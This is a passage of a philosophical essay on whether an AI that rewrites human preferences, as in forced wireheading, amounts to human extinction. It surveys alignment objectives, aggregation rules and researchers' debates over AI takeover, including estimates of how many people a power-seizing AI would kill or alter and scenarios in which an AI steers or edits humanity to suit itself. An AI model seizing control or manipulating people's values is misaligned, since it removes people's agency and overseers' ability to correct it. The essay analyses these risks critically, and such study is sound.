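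An AI might still foresee the general range of future values, just as forecasters can predict climate much further ahead than weather. Yudkowsky thought that if humanity's wishes are too unpredictable, the AI should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down. In emergencies, he thought it might be enough for the AI to be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree. So the method is plausible for short steps, such as giving up smoking, and for wishes that nearly everyone shares, such as not dying out, but much less plausible for finding out what people would want after a thousand years of growing up together.

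Carroll and colleagues class satisfying the preferences a person would have "if they had reflected longer" with the objectives that privilege one version of a person, which someone must first pick as the correct one. As the centenarian example shows, two equally thoughtful extrapolations of the same person can reach opposite preferences depending on which reflections come first, and this objective doesn't specify the order.

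| Preferences that count | Rules out the forced chair? | Lets Ana quit and learn? | Can an AI work it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | Yes | Poorly | Fairly well |
| Those after the intervention | No | Yes | Easily |
| Those she would have had without AI | Mostly | Partly | Only for small interventions |
| Meta-preferences | Only if the AI can't alter them first | Yes | Only where they don't conflict |
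| Extrapolated | Probably | Yes | Only for short steps |

### How a preference came about

Designers could look at how people acquire preferences instead of searching for the right set. Nora Ammann takes this approach in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, which distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes of value. Legitimacy here depends on procedure, as it does in politics, where a legitimate government can still govern badly. For example, two people might come to love jazz in different ways. One suspects that she is missing something and keeps going to concerts until she enjoys them. The other joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. They end up with the same taste, but only the cult member has reason to complain about the process.

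Ammann's provisional criterion is self-determination, meaning how far a person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening. This criterion gives mixed results on familiar cases.

Education is a hard case for this criterion. A six-year-old doesn't choose to go to school and can't leave, so school looks more like the cult than the concerts. The obvious defence is that good teaching makes a child better at questioning things later, including what the teacher said, whereas indoctrination makes the child worse at it. This is sensible, but it extends the criterion from control during the change to control after it. Ammann leaves parenting and education for later work.

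The legitimacy of advertising depends largely on its method. An advertisement can give Ana a reason by telling her the price of a cottage, or it can exploit a weakness by reaching her late at night, when she is tired and has just given up smoking. She can still look away from the second kind, so it is much less bad than the cult, and legitimacy seems to come in degrees.

Therapy is a largely legitimate way to change preferences, because patients usually choose it and can stop. The same is true of antidepressants, so a ban on everything that acts directly on the brain would be too broad. Charlie's chatbot fails because it delays a change he would have made himself, even though it doesn't push him toward a new preference. Ammann counts blocking legitimate change as a fault too.

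Forced wireheading fails the criterion completely, since Ana neither directs the change nor can stop it. A permanent chair that she chooses freely fails it in part, because she directs the change at the start but can't turn back once she is in the chair. The criterion therefore gives a reason to object even when nobody has used force, whereas the argument about extinction depends on force.

Applied strictly, the criterion would forbid good changes that are dangerous to stop halfway, like crossing a rope bridge. It would also forbid pressing a button that made everyone on Earth peaceful. Ammann accepts these losses because giving up the requirement could lead to much worse outcomes. The criterion can also allow bad changes. For example, a pacifist might be offered $1 million for each pill he takes, where each pill makes him 1 per cent more like a murderer and so a little more willing to take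 the next. He chooses every pill himself and could stop at any time, but eventually he no longer wants to.

### Norms for an assistant

Ammann's distinction works better as a limit on what an AI may do than as a quantity for it to maximise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that designers should base all of alignment on norms of this sort. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats human values as preferences, rationality as maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and alignment as matching an AI to those preferences.

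They object that people construct preferences from values, reasons and social norms, so a preference is evidence of what matters to someone and shouldn't be the goal. Some values also have no fixed exchange rate. People readily trade price against quality when they buy groceries, and an AI can represent that with a single score, but it can't assume that the same person has a rate for trading a career against a friendship. These critics also deny that a rational agent must have one consistent ranking of everything. If they are right, an AI has no duty to make Ana's circular preferences consistent, which removes one justification for altering her.

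They propose that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its role instead of satisfying preferences. For a general assistant, that means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and it admits that some choices are hard and leaves them to the person. It puts a person's values ahead of a passing request, lets those values grow without manipulating them, and won't harm other people on its user's behalf. With Ana, it would explain how the cottages differ and let her pick. It would help her stop smoking because she has long wanted to. It would not put her in the chair, just as Synofzik would not raise his patient's voltage to four volts.

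Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do some of this without describing it that way. People who rate a chatbot's responses usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than say what they themselves would like. The 2026 argument that many raters make up an answer when asked is consistent with this.

Researchers in the wider field still write mostly about preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) searched 576 papers that cite four influential works on training AI from human feedback, and reviewed the 94 that were really about values. Most of the 94 never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. The sample ends in 2024, so it can't show whether the critique has changed researchers' views since. Smart and colleagues also worry that developers are replacing human raters with language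 models and synthetic data, which could leave people with fewer ways to dispute the values an AI is given.

A norm can still apply after a person's preferences change. This answers defenders of preferences, who might reply that norms are just preferences because people want assistants that behave well. A pharmacist still has a duty not to hand out opioids once a customer is addicted, even though the customer now wants them. Similarly, a norm against rewiring Ana would bind the AI in the afternoon as much as in the morning, but a rule that tracks her current preferences would not. Norms are also easier to compute, because the AI has to learn only a limited set of constraints instead of ranking every possible future.

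The more serious difficulty is where the norms come from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate them, but an AI that can shape people can also shape what they agree to. Where no agreement exists, they suggest using the norms people *would* agree to, which brings back the problems of extrapolation. They also say that a good assistant allows values to change only in "normatively acceptable" ways, but they admit that nobody yet knows exactly which ways those are. Still, people can read, criticise and amend a published norm before an AI acts on it, which they can't do with an AI's private estimate of what Ana would want after long reflection.

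### Majorities and minorities

So far Ana has been the only person whose wishes mattered. With many people, the usual proposal is to add preferences up, and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports it. Suppose each person, and the AI too, has preferences that obey the axioms of expected utility, and that they share the same beliefs. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers x to y, so does the AI. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

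U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Imagine a village with one devoted drummer and nine neighbours who would like some peace. An AI could remove the drummer's love of drumming. Each neighbour would gain 2, and the drummer, judging by present wishes, would lose 10. With equal weights the total rises by 18 − 10 = 8, so the AI operates. The villagers could protect the drummer by giving that one person more than 1.8 times the weight of anyone else. With a hundred neighbours, the weight would have to be more than 20. No fixed weight can protect one person against a large enough crowd, and the theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. (Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal.)

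Other rules protect the drummer better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention giving priority to the people a decision affects most, or giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The second rule protects the drummer here, but it would permit the operation if a single neighbour hated the noise more than the drummer loved it. A personal veto over changes to one's own mind would protect the drummer whatever the neighbours felt, but it would also let someone who wanted to kill the neighbours refuse to have that desire removed.

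Coherence, as Yudkowsky defines it, depends on the strength and clarity of a wish as well as the number of people who share it, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might defeat a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent. But he conceded that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent or make sure that this minority grew up selfish too. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights. He argued that programmers who chose the outcome in advance would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

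He also argued against giving each person a separate, untouchable sphere from the beginning. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that served only the baby's own extrapolated wishes might turn it into something else. This is a fair point about babies, but it does much less to justify altering adults, who already have aims of their own. A right not to have one's mind rewired also seems a safer guess than most of the ten would be.

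It is harder to decide whether an AI should satisfy dangerous preferences. Some psychologists believe that psychopathy is largely genetic. Suppose they are right, and doctors could prevent it by editing the genes of newborn babies. Perhaps 2 to 4 per cent of people are psychopaths. Most other people would be glad to see the condition disappear, but many psychopaths reportedly think there is nothing wrong with them, and it is hard to imagine a compromise between the two groups. Unlike treating an adult, treating a newborn would at least not override aims the person already had.

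Societies mostly restrain adults' harmful actions without trying to change the desires behind them. They lock up murderers, and a good assistant refuses to help a would-be murderer or tries to talk him out of it. Restraint protects the neighbours without giving anyone the power to edit minds. It can be crueller than alteration, though, and some prisoners might prefer an operation to forty years in a cell. A prisoner's request is a reason to consider one, but consent given in custody may not be free, and B-19 was in custody when he agreed to his operation. Alteration without consent is easiest to defend when restraint can't work, for instance against someone who could release a plague from anywhere, and even then only if it is narrow and reversible. Someone would still have to decide which preferences are dangerous, and that judgment could be wrong. In 1968 the American Psychiatric Association,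 an obvious body to ask, classified homosexuality as a mental disorder.

An aggregation rule can't answer these questions because it only combines the preferences it is given. Before choosing a rule, people have to decide whether an AI may improve the total by changing those preferences. Even requiring unanimity won't protect the drummer if the AI takes the vote after the operation, because by then the drummer agrees with everyone else.

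## An AI that keeps humans alive but edits them

These rules are meant for an AI whose designers have managed to make it serve human preferences. Many researchers fear something worse, an AI with its own goals that takes control of the world. Some still hope such an AI would care about people a little. It might then let people live as they wish, but it might also keep them alive and change them until they suited it.

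### The price of sparing humanity

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. Living things contain energy it could use, and if it enclosed the sun to collect sunlight, Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligent AI could also build another, which might become a rival. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the invention of the car. The remaining horses survive because some people like having them around.

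The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the argument needs numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. To spare people, the AI would mainly have to keep Earth habitable, which might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a tiny preference about humans, for or against them, would outweigh a gain that small. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

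Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gives a similar estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025), where keeping humans alive takes about a billionth of the AI's resources. A commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he means an AI that cares enough to give up a billionth of its resources however rich it becomes. People seem to care in this way, since hardly anyone would kill everyone on Earth to gain a spare galaxy. But the commenter is right that merely preferring humans to no humans would not be enough.

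Most people also want more than to stay alive. In a related exchange with Soares, Christiano said that by care he means concern for what weak creatures themselves want. People who care about cows care a little about what the actual cows want. If they only liked how cows look, improved cow-shaped objects would satisfy them better. An AI with this sort of care would drop a plan to "help" people if it found that the plan horrified them.

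In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares grants that if developers could easily instil real caring, an AI with no human taste in art or humour might still cooperate with people, but he doubts that they can. He and Yudkowsky mainly argue that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly, as they say in *Resources for Chapter 5* on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument about editing is a secondary one, for readers who think an AI would care at least slightly.

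### Parasites and people

Yudkowsky and Soares make that argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the same site. They argue that an AI's preferences interact, so its larger preferences will distort a small preference for preserving humans. Many humans who want to preserve nature, for example, would probably get rid of mosquitoes that kill children if they had the technology. If insect larvae must eat through living flesh, they would at least have the larvae administer an anaesthetic. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to make some edits too.

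Suppose an AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares list several things this could mean.

| What the AI does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Grants anyone any wish, within a small budget | Someone wishes for humanity to be destroyed |
| Keeps people apart so they can't kill each other, then grants wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or their lives |
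| Builds a small world that meets every apparent preference | It satisfies spite and vengeance as well as love |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s | People grow wiser but remain stuck with them |
| Lets people grow and change, but steers them by its own preferences | They turn into something that suits the AI |
| Counts nearly all living things as people | It builds a paradise for nematode worms |
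| Copies everyone's brain into a simulation and leaves them to it | Whoever first masters the simulation rules it for good |

They write that these examples "aren't predictions." They expect that no AI will start down this path, and that if one did, it would do something much stranger. The list shows only that an AI can care about people in many ways and that few of them turn out well, not how likely any of them is. Soares told Christiano that their exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive but warp them, but the probability he mentioned was only "at least 1 in 1000".

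In several of the examples, the AI causes harm by granting people's existing wishes, without editing anyone. Respecting what people want now is therefore not enough to keep them safe, although people harmed by their own reckless wishes would still be human.

The steered world comes closest to the argument about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how the steering would work, but it wouldn't have to involve surgery. Suppose the AI prefers order. It gives orderly children slightly better schools and jobs, and after twenty generations nobody can imagine wanting a week in a cottage without a timetable. These people have friends, projects and arguments, so they have lost much less than Ana has in her chair. They can also revise their aims, but the AI has decided where the revisions will lead. They would be wireheaded only if the AI happened to prefer blissful people.

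Irrational preferences make people easier to steer. Soares imagines creatures with somewhat inconsistent preferences who approve each step the AI proposes, but end up somewhere they would have rejected if anyone had worked out at the start what they really wanted. Ana's trades with the voucher dealer followed the same pattern, and a dealer who was fond of her could have led her through the same circle of trades.

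The small share of resources needed to spare humanity also supports premise 4, which requires the AI to keep altering people for as long as there are people. If an AI needs only a billionth of its resources to keep humanity alive, it probably has enough to keep editing each new generation as well.

### Larvae can't refuse

The comparison with parasites is weak because people, unlike larvae, can object to what is done to them, and an AI that cared about them in Christiano's sense would take the objection seriously. He told Soares that most people trying to help a weaker species would ask its members what they wanted, learn that they did not want to be murdered, and not murder them, without first calculating anyone's extrapolated preferences. This is a good answer to the worry about sudden, drastic edits. It is a weaker answer to gradual steering, because no single generation is offered a change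 bad enough to refuse.

Humans do not always respect a refusal either. A comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes a planet of conscious beings whose conventional moral view is that the best possible future would come from building a machine that turns everything, including themselves and their children, into paperclips. The commenter predicts that a significant faction of humans would demand forcible interference, even though the beings would strongly object. Most readers will sympathise with that faction, if only for the children's sake, and an AI could feel the same way about a human custom it found appalling.

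Christiano's numbers also cover only an AI's desire for resources, which they show would hardly compete with a slight concern for people. A second preference about people would compete with that concern directly, however little the AI would give up by sparing Earth. Christiano allows for this in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he says that an AI's other preferences need not be consistent with humans surviving or thriving.

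Suppose an AI has two slight preferences about people, that they get what they want (with a weight of 3) and that they are calm (with a weight of 2). If it leaves them alone, they get everything they want but are only 20 per cent calm. If it edits them, they are completely calm, but their old wishes go unfulfilled.

Leave them alone: 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4

Edit them, judged by the wishes they have now: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

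Edit them, judged by the wishes they have afterwards: 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5

The AI leaves people alone if it scores outcomes by the wishes they already have, but edits them if it scores outcomes by whatever wishes they end up with. The second case is the mutable values problem again. If the weights are swapped, so that calm counts for 3 and wishes for 2, the AI edits people in either case. Even by their existing wishes, editing them then scores 3 and leaving them alone scores 2.6. Dividing every weight by a billion changes none of these comparisons.

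Christiano's side could reply that an AI with a universe of resources could leave the existing humans alone and make some calm ones elsewhere. Soares anticipated a similar idea with humans in the AI's position. They might copy an alien civilisation, grant the wishes of one copy and teach the other the meaning of friendship, though he was sceptical that they would. The reply works if the AI merely wants some calm humans to exist, but not if it can't stand unruly ones, just as people who hate malaria would not be content with having a harmless species of mosquito alongside the deadly one.

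An AI that cares slightly about people will therefore protect their wishes if it cares about the wishes they already have, including the wish not to be altered, and has no stronger preference about what people should be like. The first condition is demanding, but many humans meet it when dealing with strangers. The second is much harder to check, because no current AI has the option of editing all of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time today may do so for reasons that will not hold once it has far more options.

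Even an AI that met both conditions would worry some philosophers. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that an AI able to interfere in people's choices without regard to their interests dominates them, however kindly it behaves. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes. On this view, people lose their freedom even before the AI edits anyone. But people whom the AI never edits still keep much that Ana has lost.

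### Counting the rewritten

In his notes, Greenblatt estimates what would happen to people if AIs that defied their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people alive would die and that the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

Greenblatt starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would give them something in return. He sees a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would fail, for example because the AIs were impatient or were racing each other. The chance that small motives exist and are enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 per cent. After some adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everybody at 15 per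 cent. He adds about 5 percentage points for the struggle for power and about 4 for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them.

"Something equivalent" includes altering people. In a footnote, Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI modifies them without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as death, or in a way that makes them extremely different, such as by giving them wildly different preferences. For example, an AI might rewire everyone's brain to approve of it. Ana in her chair is dead by this definition. Extinction means that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years because of the takeover. Greenblatt doesn't call it extinction if people make an informed decision to turn themselves into something very inhuman. His definition therefore depends on consent, which appears in none of the five premises.

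Whether rewriting humanity counts as extinction can change a forecast a great deal. If 20 of 100 takeovers killed everyone, 30 rewrote everyone and 50 left people as they were, the chance of extinction from a takeover would be 20 per cent counting only deaths and 50 per cent under Greenblatt's definition. His own total depends much less on the definition, because he thinks rewriting is unlikely. Even if rewriting accounted for all 4 percentage points he attributes to hostile motives, excluding it would lower his figure only from 25 to about 21 per cent.

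In the comments, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that expansion alone causes something "effectively like extinction" from 15 to 25 per cent, largely because he was uncertain about what counts as extinction. He and another commenter also discussed people whose brains an AI copies into a computer without asking, and who are content with this after some reflection. Greenblatt was inclined not to call that death, but thought it made little difference to his numbers.

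A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on Redwood Research's site put the chance that AIs would care about humans even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If human-related goals did survive in an AI that had taken over, the reader expected it to satisfy them with crude simulated humans who say "amazing work!!!" all day. They put the likelihood of this at 99 per cent, a figure they said was made up. Such an AI would not need to edit living people, because simulated ones would take fewer resources.

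Levin (2026), in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects about 89 per cent of people to die if AIs take over. He doubts that an AI would stop halfway, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. His overall forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, gives a 29 per cent chance to a single category that covers both extinction and the survival of a tiny remnant of humans in zoo-like conditions. He gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 per cent of people. Read literally, this mildest category would include an AI that rewired everyone and killed no one, which he surely does not intend.

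Yudkowsky and Soares are often said to regard distorted preferences as a kind of death, but the phrase "like death" comes from the forum user Raemon, who describes their institute's view in the introduction to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* before reprinting some of their work. Soares comes closest to saying it himself in his reply to Christiano under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he does not count it as sparing us if the AI builds an "optimized" facsimile of humans. The facsimile could be a new population that replaces existing people, who would then have died in the ordinary sense. His comparison with conservationists who adjust nature to their own taste suggests that he also would not count living people as spared if an AI had altered them enough.

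The reprinted text uses an old joke to give a reason for resisting such changes. A man is glad he dislikes spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't bear the stuff. The joke works because his only objection to eating spinach is the taste. A pill that made someone want to kill, like the one the pacifist refused, is different because the objection is to the killing itself. Mr B's sudden love of Johnny Cash was similar to acquiring a taste for spinach. The chair is more like the pill, since Ana cared about her friends and plans themselves, not just about how she would feel without them. That gives her a good reason to refuse the alteration, but it doesn't show that the alteration is like dying, since people have good reasons to refuse many things that aren't.

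## Whether a wireheaded humanity would be extinct

Imagining that an AI has altered everyone makes it easier to judge whether altering people is like killing them. None of the eight billion people agreed to it, but all of them now sit in chairs like Ana's, blissful and wanting nothing else. Machines feed them, treat their illnesses, mend the chairs, and raise enough babies, each with its own chair, to keep the population steady. A doctor who examined any of them would find a healthy human being.

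*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) gives a minimal definition of human extinction: there were instances of the type "humanity" at one time, and there are none at some later time. Most of the disagreement about the chairs is over what counts as an instance, which this definition leaves open.

### What has to disappear

*Extinction*, a glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, defines a species as extinct when all its individuals have died. By this biological standard, a wireheaded humanity would be far from extinct, and it may be safer than we are, since machines would look after it. IPBES also defines functional extinction, in which a population is too small to be of any functional importance. Wireheaded people wouldn't do anything either, but this definition wouldn't apply to them because there would be eight billion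 of them.

The environmental philosopher van Dooren (2026) describes extinction as a slow unravelling of relationships that begins well before the last individual dies and continues long after. He therefore thinks it is misleading to define extinction by that death. The decline of India's vultures, for example, affected other species as well as human health, livelihoods and religious practices. On this account, a wireheaded humanity's relationships would have unravelled about as far as a species' can. However, the vultures' relationships broke down because the birds were dying, and wireheaded humans would not be dying.

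Torres (2023) distinguishes three types of extinction in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out for good. In final extinction, it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if we have successors but they lack some attribute or capacity they ought to have. Torres's example is a race of intelligent machines that replaces us but has no conscious experience.

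The first two types clearly don't apply to the chairs. The third nearly does, but Torres defines it by what our successors lack, and Ana is not her own successor. The argument about extinction uses the term more broadly, for a humanity that survives but itself loses the attribute. This difference matters only for the first generation, because Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, including the babies. They are conscious, so they have the attribute in Torres's main example. Someone who values aims will say they lack something else they ought to have, but a hedonist will disagree. So the idea of normative extinction can't prove that wireheading is terrible, because only people who already think so will apply it.

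Torres also warns about definitions of this kind. Many people who say they want to prevent human extinction define humanity by its capacities, and would be content for *Homo sapiens* to disappear if conscious machines with the right qualities took over. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources. Anyone who argues that people without aims are no longer humanity therefore has to say whether machines that have aims would count as humanity.

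In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Her closest case to wireheading is a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but without complex language, art or science, and she concludes that humanity has ended. By her definition, a wireheaded humanity would also be extinct because it would have no culture, whether or not its members could still reason or flourish.

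Her definition supports the argument better than the others do, but it has an awkward consequence. She judges that humanity has also ended in a world where everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a permanent global tyranny, because nobody there flourishes. But people under a tyranny can still love, plot and grieve, and most people would say that humanity in that world is suffering and therefore still exists. Finneron-Burns also mentions the possibility that flourishing gives humanity its value without being part of what humanity is. If the same is true of aims, wireheaded humanity still exists but has lost most of what made it worth preserving. That seems the more natural description, but it is a claim about value rather than extinction.

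The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes such losses in his category of existential risk. *Extinction of the human species* summarises his definition as a risk that could either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth too soon or permanently ruin most of its prospects of developing well. His examples of the second kind include permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches technological maturity, and flawed realisation, in which it does but the result is irreparably bad. The chairs would be one or the other, depending on whether the AI goes on developing technology. However, the AI is also intelligent life that originated on Earth. If it built a splendid civilisation of its own while humans sat in their chairs, the chairs might not count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition.

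Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a definition that turns the question into a fraction. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where that value is whatever a painless extinction today would destroy. If V is the value of the future we would otherwise have and W the value of the wireheaded one, the fraction lost is

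(V − W) / V.

Suppose V is 100. If W, the value of endless bliss without aims, is 5, wireheading destroys 95 per cent of the value, which is close to extinction. If W is 60, the loss is 40 per cent, and if W is 150, as a hedonist might think, wireheading is a large gain. Premise 5, that ending everything that depends on people's aims is relevantly like extinction, is therefore true only if W is low.

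Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that many "existential" catastrophes aren't obviously about whether anything exists. *Existential risk is badly named*, a forum post, suggests discussing extinction, collapse, flawed realisation and plateauing separately, because extinction and collapse are bad on many more moral theories than the other two. Under that scheme the chairs would be a flawed realisation or a plateau, and people could call them a disaster without calling them extinction.

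### Has Ana survived?

The word "extinction" fits less well if the people in the chairs are the same people who used to live on Earth, as they are on a bodily view of personal identity. The woman in the chair is the same living animal as the woman who won a week in a cottage.

On psychological views, a person's survival depends on continuity of mind instead. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit counts direct connections between a person at one time and a person at another, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still having a belief or desire. Two people at different times are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Continuity is an unbroken chain of strong connections.

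Suppose Ana normally has 1,000 connections with the previous day. If the AI removes 700 of them in an afternoon, the chain breaks, and by this criterion the person who remains is not Ana. If it removes only her aims and leaves her memories, beliefs and skills, perhaps 800 connections remain and Ana has survived. If it replaces a tenth of what remains of her old mind each day, she always keeps at least 900 connections with the day before, so the chain never breaks. After a month, though, only about 4 per cent of the original connections remain. Her survival therefore depends on the AI's method and speed, although she could end up equally blissful and aimless in every case.

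The philosopher Marya Schechtman has developed narrative views, which tie identity to a person's understanding of their life as an unfolding story. If Ana keeps her memories, she can tell her story up to the alteration, but nothing she does afterwards follows from what came before, and there will be no further events to tell. That counts against her survival, but not decisively, because a serious accident can also disconnect a patient's later life from their earlier one without anyone thinking that the patient has been replaced.

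Parfit argued that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter in survival, and that a person can have them without identity. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be Parfit, because they are two people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other, so strictly speaking he has not survived. But it would be odd to think this as bad as ordinary death, since either transplant alone would have saved him.

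A defender of the argument needs the reverse, that a person can keep their identity and lose most of what matters. Another of Parfit's examples comes close to this. A young Russian who expects to inherit vast estates plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he asks his wife to hold him to the plan even if he later begs her not to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. She may well feel bound by her promise to the young man, even if the middle-aged man objects. Still, nobody would treat the middle-aged man's change of ideals as an actual death. If weak connections to an earlier self amounted to death, the children that most 60-year-olds once were would count as dead.

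Theories of identity help to show what the AI has done to each person, but even a clear answer about whether Ana survives the alteration would not settle whether humanity is extinct. Humanity has carried on even though everyone who was alive in 1850 has died. It is also possible that every person now alive could survive the alteration while everything they did together came to an end.

### The comparison with dementia

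Relatives of people with severe dementia often say that they lost the person years before the death. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote about Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. She liked to read mysteries, but her place in the book moved at random from day to day. Dworkin thought the wishes she had before her illness should still govern her care. Critics object that this could mean letting a contented woman die to honor wishes she no longer has. Desire theorists face the same choice between Ana's earlier and later desires.

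The comparison with dementia fails in other respects. Dementia destroys memory and understanding, which Ana may still have. It often brings fear and confusion, while she is blissful. Many people with advanced dementia still enjoy company and want comfort from people they love, whereas the AI took these things from Ana. They also live among people who remember their plans, speak for them and look after their children. In a wireheaded world, nobody is left to do this. Dementia is also an illness, whereas the AI did this to Ana.

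None of this lowers anyone's moral status. A person with dementia can suffer, be comforted, and be treated well or badly, and killing them is murder. Losing abilities makes a person worse off, which is usually a reason to help them more. Finneron-Burns makes reason part of her definition of humanity, but she is defining a collective. Humanity might have ended by her definition if nobody could reason, but each person would still have as strong a claim to care as before.

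### Going extinct and being extinct

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as philosophers distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short, but they disagree about whether the resulting state is also bad.

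Forced wireheading least resembles extinction in how it happens, since nobody dies and any pain is brief. A slow version that people could see coming would resemble it more closely. Torres argues that an approaching extinction would cause a kind of despair that other disasters don't, because nobody can take comfort in the thought that life will go on. The last unaltered person would also have nobody to talk to, like the survivor who wanders an empty world in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, despite living among eight billion contented people.

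Torres holds, with some qualifications, what he calls an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early death involved in going extinct. By that measure, forced wireheading has almost nothing in common with a violent extinction, but it may have more in common with a painless one. If an AI killed everyone instantly and without warning, equivalence theorists would disagree about whether that was bad, because they disagree about whether death can harm someone who never feels it. Those who think it can could also say that wireheading harms Ana even though she never feels the harm. Torres also describes a version of the view about right and wrong, on which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People could reasonably reject any principle that let an AI rewire them against their will, so forcing wireheading on them would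 be wrong whether or not the result resembled extinction.

Further-loss views hold that the state of being extinct is also bad, because of everything that would no longer exist. Wireheading would cause some of these losses to a greater extent than others.

| What humanity would lose | If everyone died | If an AI wireheaded everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | All of it | None |
| Projects | All | All, unless the AI finishes some |
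| Relationships | All | All, though the people are still there |
| Agency | All | Nearly all |
| Future generations | All | None, if births continue |
| The capacity to correct mistakes | All | All, unless an outsider restores it |

Some philosophers think extinction would be bad because it would leave human projects unfinished, such as achieving world peace or a complete scientific theory of the universe. The chairs would bring a kind of peace, and the AI might complete the science, but no human would read it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler lists friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would disappear with us. These all require people to take an interest in one another, so they would also disappear in the chairs, where Ana may still remember her grandmother but has no reason to think about her.

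Hans Jonas thought that humans matter partly because they are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for what they do, so morality would vanish from the universe without them. Wireheaded humans would not take responsibility for anything. But an AI able to wirehead humanity might also be able to understand moral reasons. If so, morality would survive, though the only remaining moral agent would have done something appalling.

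The comparison with extinction is weakest when it comes to future generations. The philosophers Peter Singer and Nick Beckstead, writing with Matthew Wage, said that the worst thing about human extinction would be the absence of future generations. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next ten million years. A steady population of eight billion wireheaded people, each living for a century, would total 800 trillion blissful lives over the same period. For anyone who judges the future by adding up happy lives, wireheading would avoid the worst consequence of extinction.

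The comparison works much better for people who care most about what Henry Sidgwick called ideal goods, such as science, art and moral progress. Finneron-Burns points out that such people should not prefer her virus to extinction, because both destroy what they value. For the same reason, they should not prefer the chairs to extinction.

Losing the capacity to correct mistakes differs from the other losses because it affects how many of them can be recovered. A society that neglects friendship or science may come to regret it and change, but if wireheading everyone was a mistake, no wireheaded person will ever find out. This loss should worry even people who are unsure whether the others matter.

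### Objections to calling it extinction

An obvious objection is that the people in the chairs still have feelings and interests. Neglect could hurt Ana if her feeding tube became infected, whereas it can't hurt an extinct animal like the dodo. A defender of the extinction claim should concede this and claim only that the losses resemble those of extinction. Even that resemblance is incomplete, because extinction also destroys pleasure, which survives here in enormous quantities.

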